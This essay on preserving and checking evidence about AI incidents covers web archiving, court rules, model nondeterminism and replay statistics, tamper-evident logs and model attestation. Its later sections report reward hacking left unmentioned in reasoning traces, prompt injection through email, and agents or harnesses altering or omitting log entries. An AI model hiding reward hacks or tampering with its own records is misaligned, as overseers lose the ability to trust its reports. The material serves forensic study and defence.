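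Social media posts disappear faster. Pew collected nearly 5 million tweets in the spring of 2023 and checked them daily until mid-June, by which time 18% were no longer visible. Half of those had disappeared within six days. xAI deleted some of Grok's antisemitic posts, which would have been hard to study later if nobody had copied them in the first hours. Anyone collecting posts about an incident should do so in the first week, without waiting for the company's explanation.

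Companies also revise their own documents in place. In January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies and removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website several voluntary commitments it had made alongside the Biden administration. Anthropic said it still stood by them. The removal may have been innocent, but a reader of the site that week would have had to know the commitments had been there to notice they were gone.

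Routine pages can matter just as much in a dispute. The retention periods in the previous section come from help pages that the companies update. A family asking in 2028 what a company promised about a chat from 2026 will need the 2026 version of the page. A developer can also correct a system card, the report on a model's tests and risks that it publishes with the model, and post the new PDF at the same address. A reader who saved the original and recorded its hash can at least show later that the two files differ.

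A few projects watch such documents. The Midas Project tracks AI companies' safety policies, Open Terms Archive records successive versions of online services' terms, and ConductAtlas does something similar. They fetch each page at intervals and compare it with the last copy, so a reader can see which sentence was removed and roughly when. They miss changes made before someone adds a page to the list, and they can miss an edit that a company makes and reverses between two visits. Anthropic's dated archive of system prompts is a rare case of a company keeping such a record itself.

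Research papers are better preserved than most of what they cite. Publishers give journal articles permanent identifiers, and several library schemes keep copies in case a publisher's site disappears. Models have no comparable protection. A paper that tested GPT-4 in 2023 will still be readable in 2040, but its link to the developer's documentation may by then describe other models, and nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat the test once the snapshot is unavailable. Klein and colleagues noticed the same gap in preservation for software and datasets, which are sometimes the main result of the research, while the article does little more than advertise them.

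A link to a shared chat is probably the weakest kind of citation. The page is on the AI company's site, so either the company or the user who shared it can take it down, and the user may have good reasons to. A journalist who quotes such a chat should save the whole page before publishing, because if the chat is deleted, publication will probably be the reason.

### How an archive captures a page

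The nonprofit Internet Archive's Wayback Machine uses a crawler to find web pages, such as an AI company's new safety policy. A crawler is a program that fetches pages and follows their links. It requests the policy page from the company's server, much as a browser would, then fetches the images, style files and scripts that the page's code references.

The archive writes all of this into a WARC file (short for Web ARChive), the standard container for captured pages. For each item, the file holds the address, the crawler's request, the server's full reply with its status code, the time of capture, and usually a hash of the contents. The time comes from the archive's own clock, so the company can't backdate a capture, but everyone else has to trust the archive. (A later section covers trusted timestamps and hash structures that reduce the need for trust.)

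Playback software shows the page years later by loading the stored files into the reader's browser and rewriting the links so that images come from the archive instead of the live site. Archivists call this replay, which is unrelated to rerunning a model. If the archive has no copy of an image from that day, it uses the copy closest in date. The reader may then see text from March beside a chart from August, under a banner that gives only the March date. *Only one out of five archived web pages existed as presented*, a 2015 paper cited in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026), states its finding in its title. This hardly matters for a plain text policy, but an investigator using a page of test results with charts should look up the capture time of each chart separately.

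The Memento protocol lets software find captures by date. The software sends the original address and a target date to an archive's TimeGate, which returns the closest capture. The software can also request a TimeMap, which lists every capture with its time. An aggregator can merge the lists from many archives, and Jones and colleagues searched 19 archives this way. The closest capture may be from after the event, when the company had already edited the page, so it is better to compare the last capture before the event with the first one after it. If they match, the page probably stayed the same in between.

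### Crawling everything, or saving what someone cites

The Wayback Machine saves many pages without being asked. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up 5.4 million addresses from Pew's data. About 26% were dead, but the Wayback Machine held copies of most of those, so only about one address in ten was dead with no saved copy. Another 18% were live but in no archive that the researchers checked, and will be lost if their owners take them down. The researchers relied on status codes, so they too would have counted some error pages as live.

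Even when an archive has a copy of a page, it may not have one from the right time. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) report in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* that the addresses in the Old Dominion sample had 3.8 billion captures, an average of about 139 each. The median was only seven, because a few pages with millions of captures raised the average. Around 6.4 million addresses had just one capture, and the crawler didn't visit 83% of the sample in 2021.

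If an archive captures a page seven times over three years at even intervals, the captures are six months apart. A version of the page that was up for four days, the length of time the flattering version of GPT-4o was in use, has about a 2% chance of being captured. The Wayback Machine presumably captures the main pages of large AI companies much more often, but it may not do so for a help page about deleted chats.

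Perma.cc, a service from Harvard's law school library, lets authors and editors archive the pages they cite. They enter an address, and Perma.cc immediately saves the page and returns a permanent link to print beside the original. Partner libraries support the service so that the links don't depend on a single organisation. The person citing the page makes the capture, so it dates from the right day or close to it. In Klein and colleagues' sample, by contrast, about 75% of the links had no archived copy from within two weeks of publication, according to infoDOCKET's *The Trouble with Reference Rot* (2015).

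The Supreme Court slowly came to a similar solution. Marketplace's *Link rot and Supreme Court justices* (2013) reported that the Court's staff were printing the pages that justices cited and putting them in a folder. The Court now tries to save cited material as PDFs, according to its *Online Sources Cited in Opinions*. Price's *New Service Works to Improve Link Rot Problem* (2017) describes a service, set up by Berkeley's law library, that captures cited pages as soon as an opinion comes out. Saving a page when it is cited also catches simple mistakes. *Broken Government Links from Supreme Court 2013-2014 term* lists a link in a 2014 majority opinion that failed, and may never have worked, because it had the letter "l" in place of a slash.

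Perma.cc saves only what somebody has already decided to cite, and people who write about an AI incident start citing sources after it has happened. The company's policy from the month before will survive only if the Wayback Machine captured it. After the incident, a journalist or lawyer can use either service, since the Wayback Machine also saves pages on request. Whoever makes the capture should read it, as it may contain only a cookie notice.

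Owners of incident databases can automate some of this. *Internet Archive and Automattic launch new tool to combat link rot* (Gülen, 2026) describes a free add-on for WordPress, the most widely used website software. The add-on scans a site's links, archives the linked pages and sends readers to the saved copy when a link breaks. It works only if the Internet Archive can capture the page. It also doesn't help with content drift, because it checks only whether a link works and not whether the page has changed.

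### Getting a capture into evidence

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering a Wayback Machine printout in a US federal court to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the printout is what the party says it is. This is a fairly low standard. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a computer crime case, the federal appeals court in New York accepted Wayback Machine captures because the Internet Archive's office manager had testified about how the archive makes them and had compared the printouts with its stored copies.

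Parties seldom need a live witness now. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic process produces accurate records. Rule 902(14) allows the same for a copy that the person has checked against the original, usually by comparing hashes. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object. The Internet Archive supplies a standard affidavit for its captures, in which it warns that the date applies to the page's code and not to the images, so a single capture can contain material from different dates.

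Some judges have gone further and accepted captures without a witness or certificate, treating the Wayback Machine as a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. The federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected this in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a dispute over the terms of an online auction. The decision seems only partly right to me. The affidavit is easy to get, but a claimant who forgets to ask for one can lose good evidence.

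Authentication establishes only that the page existed in that form. A court will generally admit a company's own policy page when a claimant offers it against the company. An authentic capture of a news story about an AI failure proves that the newspaper published the story, but the rule against hearsay usually prevents a party from using the story to prove that the failure happened.

### What the crawler doesn't see

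The Internet Archive lists logins, paywalls, script-heavy pages, and sites that block robots among the obstacles to archiving. Logins are the most serious obstacle for AI incidents, because nearly every chatbot conversation takes place behind one. No public archive holds the chats of Adam Raine or Stein-Erik Soelberg, apart from whatever somebody made public.

A web archive keeps only the version of a personalised page that its crawler received. The site may show different terms to visitors in Germany and Texas, or test a new notice on a tenth of its users. A capture of a company's US privacy policy can therefore be accurate, yet show a page that an injured person in Munich may never have seen.

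Archived pages that depend on scripts or a live database can lose their content or functions. Liebler and Liebert mention EveryBlock, a local news service that its owner shut down suddenly in 2013. The archived version lost all its search functions, which were the point of the site. Zhang found that where a full browser got the main content, a simple fetch that had reported success still missed it for 11.4% of pages. However, the full browser took about twelve times as long per page, and some sites blocked it as well.

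Site owners can also ask the Internet Archive to exclude their pages, which hides existing captures too. There are decent reasons to allow this, such as protecting a private person's address, but a company could also use it to hide a page that has become embarrassing. A copy saved locally or on Perma.cc would survive such a request, so it is safer not to rely on a single archive.

Web archives cover training data especially poorly. Large image collections for AI training are often distributed as lists of web addresses, so anyone who wants to inspect the images must download them again. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) looked up a million image addresses from one such collection in the Wayback Machine and found captures for only 22.7%. An investigator who suspects that a particular image taught a model something harmful may have its exact address and still be unable to see it.

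### Publishers shut the archive out

Reddit and some news publishers have recently widened these gaps by blocking web archives. In August 2025 Reddit, a discussion site whose users are often the first to report AI failures, restricted the Wayback Machine to little more than Reddit's home page because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that the New York Times, the Guardian and USA Today Co. had started blocking the archive by early 2026 for fear that AI companies would use its copies as training data. Sandlin (2026), in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition*, cites a Forbes count of 23 major news sites that block the archive's crawler.

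By May more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab analysis that Techdirt quotes. Many belong to five of the country's seven largest owners of local newspapers, so a few companies' decisions account for much of the total. A local paper may be the only one to report a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, or a school chatbot that gave a pupil dangerous advice. If the paper then closes or redesigns its site, the incident database is left with a dead link and no archived copy.

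The publishers' worry is reasonable, since free archived copies weaken their position when they try to sell the same articles to AI companies. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) gives the main reply in its title and compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep its back issues. The reply is probably right about the largest AI companies, which can pay for licences or collect articles from the publishers' own sites. It would be better for the archive to capture the articles now and open them to the public after some years, or earlier to courts and researchers. That would protect most of the articles' commercial value, which is highest when the news is new. If publishers block the archive instead, the missing articles can later be recovered only from the publishers' own files.

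Even a perfect archive would preserve only what was on the page. A capture of Grok's posts from 8 July 2025 can prove that the account published those words, and perhaps when, but not which instructions the model had received, which snapshot was running, or whether the same input would have produced the same words again. A shared chat has the same limit, and so does a system card, which records what the developer reported about its tests, not what the model did for a particular user. Investigators need access to the model itself to find out how it produced an answer.

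## Running the system again to find the cause

An investigator who can still run the model can repeat the request that led to harm, count how often the harmful answer comes back, and then change one part of the input to see what difference it makes. The same request can produce a different answer each time, so these runs are experiments rather than a replay of what happened.

### What a replay needs

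Suppose a clinic's AI assistant told a patient to take twice the safe dose of a drug. To repeat the request faithfully, an investigator needs everything that could have affected the answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include less obvious items, such as input preprocessing and routing between models. Investigators will seldom have all of this, and what they can conclude depends on which items are missing.

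| Missing item | What the investigator can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Weights | How the original model behaves, since any test is of a substitute |
| Full context | Whether something in the input, such as a hidden instruction, prompted the answer |
| Sampling settings | How often the system gave this answer in normal use |
| Random seed | Whether this setup would have produced this exact answer, though its frequency can still be estimated |
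| Retrieval contents | Whether a faulty document caused the error |
| Tool responses | Whether an agent misread a correct result or acted reasonably on a wrong one |
| Serving software and hardware | Whether a small difference in the text comes from the cause under test or from the arithmetic |

An investigator can easily get the context slightly wrong. While comparing a Llama model's answers on different chips for *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the model's standard template inserts the current date into the system prompt. If the tests ran over two days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different answers on different chips only because the date had changed. An investigator who reruns the clinic's request a year later may also change the date without noticing.

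Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects. A replay should not send an email or transfer money a second time, so the investigator has to feed the agent the recorded tool responses. This works only while the agent issues the same commands as before. If it searches for something else at the fourth step, the log contains no matching response, and the investigator must invent one or stop.

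### Why the same input can give different answers

At temperatures above zero, serving software typically adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so reusing the seed gives the same numbers. At temperature zero, the software adds no random numbers, so the same input should give the same answer every time.

Running an AI system again often doesn't reproduce the original output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which an open Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New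 York" and eight as "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up so many numbers that the order still affects the result.

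The order changes mainly because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Since traffic varies from moment to moment, the same question can go through different arithmetic each time. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got the same result to the last bit, which is evidence against the common explanation that the order changes because a chip's many cores finish their work at slightly different times.

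Usually this has no visible effect on the answer, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs had almost nothing in common.

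To reproduce the clinic's answer exactly, an investigator might therefore need to know how many other requests shared the chip at each step. Few companies are likely to log this. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the content of those requests can matter too for models that send each token to one of several specialised sub-networks.

### Making answers repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the model's core operations so that the order of the sums no longer depends on batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

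The developers of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, adopted the idea within two weeks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Its rival vLLM now has a similar mode. Neither program's mode is fully reliable. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested each mode in two configurations, varying factors such as the batch size and whether the server processed the prompt in one piece. Three of the four configurations passed every comparison on a Llama model, but on a Gemma model all four failed some comparisons of every kind. They compared raw scores, which can differ slightly without changing the text. Their own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons, and they gave a machine-checked proof that it should, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of SGLang and vLLM.

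Companies don't make every answer repeatable mainly because doing so slows the system. Gond and colleagues found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415, slowing the other ten requests too. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in blocks of fixed size and redoes any that don't match. This mostly limits the slowdown to requests that need repeatable answers. A clinic could request them for questions about doses but not for appointment reminders.

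Running a model on a different chip can also change its answer. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% depending on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. By fixing the order in which numbers are added, they got bit-identical results from three generations of Nvidia chips for the layers that do most of the computation. This would help anyone who needs to run an old model after its original hardware is no longer available.

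But all of this has to be in place before the incident. An investigator who switches on a repeatable mode afterwards will get the same answer on every run, but it may not be the answer the patient received. For example, someone investigating one of the eight "New York City" answers could well get "Queens" every time.

Customers who rent a model have much less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting that makes answers "(mostly) deterministic" and a fingerprint, returned with each answer, that changes when OpenAI alters its systems. Microsoft, which offers the same setting, warns that longer answers vary more even with a fixed seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the random choice of tokens, which a seed controls, from the rounding, which it doesn't. The setting may also be discontinued. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum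 noted that OpenAI had marked it as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one. The fingerprint is still worth saving where a provider offers it, because a changed value means the replay may be running on a different setup.

### Checking the recorded answer

Someone with the weights can examine a recorded harmful answer without waiting for it to recur. Karvonen and colleagues give a trusted copy of the model the original request and the recorded answer. Using the same seed, they work out which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the recorded text up to that point, and measure how far the recorded token falls short of that choice. Because the copy always continues from the recorded text, an early difference doesn't invalidate later comparisons.

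More than 98% of tokens matched when the setup was right. The method detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller deviations took more tokens to detect. For one Llama model, reliably detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 took up to a few thousand tokens, and it was harder still for a larger Qwen model on mixed hardware. A single answer to a patient might therefore be long enough to reveal a heavily compressed model but not a slightly wrong setting.

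The same calculation shows how likely the model was to pick each recorded token. If the wrong dose had a probability of 40%, the clinic has a serious problem, whereas a probability of one in 50,000 means the error was very unlikely. Ordinary replays would take a long time to distinguish one in 50,000 from zero.

### How many replays are enough

If a harmful answer has probability p on each replay, the chance that none of n independent replays produces it is (1 − p)^n. If 300 replays produce no harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on p is just under 1%, the value at which that result would have a 5% chance of occurring. Dividing 3 by the number of replays gives a quick approximation of this bound. So this result is good evidence that the rate is below one in 100, but it does little to distinguish between lower rates.

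| True rate of the harmful answer | Chance of seeing it in 300 replays | Chance in 3,000 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Nearly 100% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3% | About 300,000 |

At a rate of one in 10,000, a chatbot that answers a million such questions would give about 100 harmful answers. The investigation starts with someone who received one of those answers, not with a typical user, so it isn't surprising when running the system again doesn't reproduce the harmful answer.

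For the same reason, a company can't discredit a user's transcript by failing to reproduce it. Suppose someone thinks the transcript is equally likely to be genuine or forged by the user, and that if it is genuine, the system behaves this way about once in 1,000 runs. The chance that 300 replays would all fail to reproduce the behavior is then 74% if the transcript is genuine and 100% if it is forged. After 300 failed replays, that person should raise their estimate of the chance of forgery only from 50% to 57%. The company's own log of the conversation, if it kept one, would be much better evidence.

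The formula assumes that each replay is independent. At temperature zero on an otherwise idle machine, every replay may repeat the same arithmetic, in which case 300 identical answers would count as one observation. The investigator needs to vary the server load as real traffic would, or use the original temperature if it was above zero. They should also decide beforehand what counts as the same failure. The most common exact text about Feynman appeared in fewer than 8% of runs, although nearly all the answers agreed on Queens.

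Rerunning a chatbot is rarely too expensive. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, generating 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each costs $30. Replaying an agent 3,000 times at a million tokens per run would cost $30,000, and someone would still have to judge the results.

### Changing one thing at a time

Once the harmful answer recurs often enough to count, the investigator can look for its cause. In the clinic's case there are three suspects: an edit to the system prompt, a drug leaflet with a misprint in the retrieval store, and a recent model update. The investigator runs the recorded setup 300 times, then changes one item, keeps everything else the same and runs it again. The results, invented here, might be:

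| Setup | Harmful answers in 300 replays |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 60 |
| Earlier system prompt | 57 |
| Corrected leaflet | 0 |
| Earlier model version | 3 |

The prompt edit made no detectable difference, since a gap of three could easily be chance. The misprint was necessary, or nearly so. But the earlier model usually handled the misprint correctly, so the update contributed too. The clinic and the provider could each point to the other's mistake, and both would be partly right.

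A test that starts from a harmless setup could miss this. An investigator who added the faulty leaflet to the earlier system would see three harmful answers in 300 and might rule out the leaflet. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the advisory firm's suspect document could likewise be part of the cause even though it did not reproduce the behaviour on its own. When two changes may work together, the investigator should test the system with neither change, with each change alone, and with both together.

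Even a well-designed change can alter more than intended. Deleting the leaflet also shortens the input and moves other passages, so it is better to replace it with a correct leaflet of similar length. Rare failures also require many replays: an investigator needs about 23,500 of each setup to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of two in 1,000 from one in 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level.

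With an agent, restarting from different points in the recorded run can be more efficient. Suppose the agent sends the money in 1 of 100 continuations that start just before it opened an email, and in 70 of 100 that start just after. The investigator should then read that email carefully.

Changing the input cannot show why the model was susceptible. Someone may have poisoned its training data or planted a hidden trigger, or the model may just be bad at spotting misprints. To look for these causes, an investigator needs the developer's saved versions of the model from before and after the suspect training.

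### When only a substitute is available

If the original model is gone, the investigator can try the recorded input on its successor or on an open model. If a hidden instruction in an email takes over three unrelated models, for example, the email is dangerous, and a regulator has good reason to ask the provider for its records. But this result doesn't prove that the instruction took over the original model.

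A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the provider may have trained the successor to resist this attack. Replaying the incident on the successor also can't set an upper bound on the original's failure rate, however many times the investigator does it.

Sometimes the successor model rejects the recorded request. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer lets users set the temperature, according to OpenRouter. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model returns an error if a request forces it to use a tool. An investigator who has to edit the request to make it run has changed both the input and the model.

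### How far to trust a saved reasoning trace

A saved reasoning trace may not be enough to replace the 1,200 replays, even if the clinic's trace contains the line "the leaflet gives 20 mg". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will escape notice and that the method may stop working as developers change how they train models.

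Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of this. During training, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without properly doing the task) was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. In the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google reports that the share of reward hacks the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, even though features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions.

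In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. Google studied a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures are not error rates for Argon's traces.

A clean trace can become weaker evidence that an answer involved no shortcut. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers involve a shortcut and honest answers never mention one. At the start of Google's run, about 11 of the 911 clean traces would hide a shortcut, or 1.2%. By the end, 36 of 936 would, or 3.9%. A clean trace would still make a shortcut less likely than the 10% the investigator started from, but by much less than before, and the investigator would need the training records to know this.

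An admission in the trace is usually stronger evidence than silence, though it too can be wrong about the cause. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes how the company's researchers study transcripts in which models sabotage research. They read the reasoning cautiously, because it may not be faithful, and also check how the behaviour changes in similar runs or when they remove something. The clinic's investigator can do the same by correcting the leaflet and running the system again. If the model still gives the double dose, the leaflet wasn't the reason, whatever the trace contains. Asking the model afterwards why it gave the dose is less useful, because it can only compose a new explanation from the text in front of it.

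There is often no full trace to test. One developer's post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, points out that Opus 4.7 hides its reasoning unless the customer requests a summary, so a company that upgraded without changing its code may have stopped saving any reasoning. Newer designs may also put less of the reasoning into words. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), The Information reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual sequence of written steps.

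It may take years to find out how far a model's reasoning traces can be trusted. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, which makes its traces easier to doubt. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures it did not exist yet. Researchers could discover it later only because they could still run the model.

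## Proving that a record is complete and unaltered

A replay starts from the recorded request, so anyone who edits the clinic's log can mislead the investigator who reruns that request. The clinic may itself be under investigation, in which case its assurance that the log is intact is weak evidence. Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the clinic, but how much depends on which of three claims the clinic makes about its log.

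| Claim | How it could be false | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The record is unchanged | Someone edits the dose after the patient complains | Hashes, hash chains, Merkle trees and outside timestamps |
| Nothing is missing | The software never logged the harmful answer | Sequence numbers, a second record kept by someone else, and receipts held by users |
| The record was true when written | The log names a model that did not produce the answer | A second record of the same event, and model version attestation |

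### From one hash to a million records

Hashing each record exposes later edits, but if a clinic keeps the hashes beside the records, an employee who changes a dose in a record can replace its hash too. Hashing records separately also doesn't reveal whether a whole record is missing.

In a hash chain, each hash covers both the new record and the previous hash, so changing one record changes its hash and every later one. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that checking the hashes caught all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in short chains. Those chains used a secret key that the attacker didn't have. Someone with the key could alter a record and recompute the hashes from that point on, producing a chain that passes the check. Only an outsider who had kept one of the replaced hashes could expose the change.

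A chain is also inefficient for checking a single record. In a log of 2^20 records (about a million), a patient whose record came early might need 34 megabytes of later hashes to connect it to the newest hash.

A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. The clinic's software hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many. It repeats the pairing until, after 20 rounds, only one hash is left, called the root. To show that the patient's record belongs to the log, the clinic supplies the partner hash from each round, which comes to 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The patient's lawyer hashes the record, hashes the result together with each of the 20 hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. If the log doubles, the proof grows by 32 bytes.

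As the log grows, a similarly short proof can show that the new version contains all of the old one, unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites to browsers, already works this way. *Right to History* (2026) proposes logging AI agents' actions in the same way, and cites an older design that needs a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events.

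The clinic still has to show when the log existed. It can send the root to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time and never sees the records. RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines the format, and *NovaFabric* (2026) uses it to seal the complete record of an agent's session. One timestamp on the root covers every record in the log. It proves that the records existed by that time, but not that they were written when the events happened. A clinic that timestamps its log once a day has up to a day to alter a record before the timestamp covers it.

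### What an intact log can leave out

A harness is the software that runs an agent's tools and writes its log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness. The study then made aider omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check because aider had computed the hashes from the false text.

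Logs also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the logs showed that anything was missing.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues tested whether AI models and people could spot logs that had been altered in one place. The most reliable model flagged 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people caught 37% of the altered logs.

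Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no method of reading a log can guarantee that it is complete. Suppose a firm claims that its agent sends external emails only with a person's permission, and the agent's log contains two emails, both permitted. Those may be the only emails the agent sent, or it may have sent a third without permission and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict, which would be wrong in one of them. Signing the log or depositing its hashes with an outsider would not reveal the third email, because it was never in the log.

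The firm's claim is much easier to disprove than to support. A single email in the mail server's records with no matching entry in a complete list of permissions disproves it. To support the claim, the firm needs an independent record that would contain every email the agent sent. Zhao's proof assumes that the agent never invents actions and that the independent record is accurate, which may not hold in real cases.

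### Records kept by someone else

Sequence numbers can reveal some missing entries. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, each log entry contains a number and the previous entry's hash, and the checking software reports any jump in the numbers. This catches an entry deleted after it was written, but not an event that was never logged, because that event never got a number. The check works better if someone other than the log's keeper issues the numbers. For example, the clinic could number each request before sending it to the provider, which would then have to account for every number.

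A second log recorded outside the harness is stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues put one recorder between the harness and the model, and used another to log every program started and every file changed. Software then checked the harness's own log against these records for missing or invented entries. With rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. When the researchers made a harness report a failed test as passed to both the model and the log, the recorded messages didn't help because they contained the same false result. The test program's own exit code revealed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

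The method has been tested only on coding tasks of up to seven minutes. An AI attacker that knew the rules also got past the original check by copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. All 35 such attempts passed, but a stricter version of the check stopped the attacker in the next round.

The company that runs both logs could still alter both. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched the outside record exactly. A clinic and its model provider are well placed to check each other's logs, but not if their contract requires the provider to store nothing. The provider could still make the check possible by keeping a 32-byte hash of each exchange and deleting the text.

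Outsiders should also hold copies of the log's roots. Otherwise a company could show one version of its log to a regulator and another to a patient, each internally consistent. If the regulator and the patient's lawyer compare roots, they will see that the versions differ.

Users can also help verify that the log is complete. With each answer, the company could send a signed receipt containing the record's number, the time, and a hash of the question and answer. The user could later demand proof that the record is in the log. If 2% of users check their receipts and a company drops 100 records, the chance that at least one affected user notices is about 87%. The chance is only 2% if the company drops a single record, though it is higher if that user has a reason to check, as an injured patient would. Receipts would also protect the company against forged transcripts, which are hard to detect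 through replays.

All of this depends on keeping the log where the system it describes can't alter it. OpenClaw can run commands on the same machine that stores its transcripts, so an agent that went wrong, or an attacker who controlled it, could edit them. The agent should be able to add entries through a separate service but not change them, and it should have no copy of the signing key. In the *Hearsay* tests with the outside recorder, the harness could reach the network only through the recorder, so it couldn't contact the model unobserved.

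None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Moving the log to another of the company's servers protects it from the agent but not from the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges this limit for any log the operator controls.

### Which model gave the answer

Two logs can match and both be wrong about which model was used. If the provider secretly sends the clinic's request to a cheaper model, both the clinic's log and the provider's may still name the expensive one. Model version attestation is meant to establish which model handled the request. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want it to also cover the configuration, the retrieval store and the serving software, which is more than most current methods attempt.

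The method with the least overhead is a signed statement. With each answer, the provider signs the hash of the weights, the settings, the time, and a hash of the prompt and answer. Signing takes well under a millisecond and adds a few hundred bytes. The provider can still lie, but it can't later deny what it signed. If a court obtains the weights and their hash doesn't match the signed one, the statement is evidence against the provider.

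**Trusted hardware** lets outsiders check which software and weights a provider has loaded without relying on the provider's own statement. As the software and weights load, the chip computes their hashes and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider then compares the hashes with published ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this as the most robust protection against a provider that swaps models in software. It works only if outsiders know which hashes to expect, which in practice means publishing the serving software and some way to check the weights. The overhead is fairly low because the chip still does the ordinary computation. However, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protections of its H100 chip. This exclusion matters more here than it would against a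 remote hacker, because the provider usually has physical access to the chips.

**Statistical checks** compare traces of the computation with those from a trusted copy of the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save the 128 largest numbers in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens. Large numbers change little when a different chip does the additions in a different order. Each set is packed into a 258-byte fingerprint, so a 1,000-token answer needs about 8 kilobytes. Saving the fingerprints adds 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check takes 81 milliseconds.

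In the tests, TOPLOC made no errors. It recognised honest answers across different chips and rejected answers that came from other models or were produced with an undisclosed system prompt, including a short one telling the model to praise tacos. The cut-off was 38 of the 128 numbers disagreeing in scale. At most 28 disagreed in honest runs, and at least 67 did with the altered prompts.

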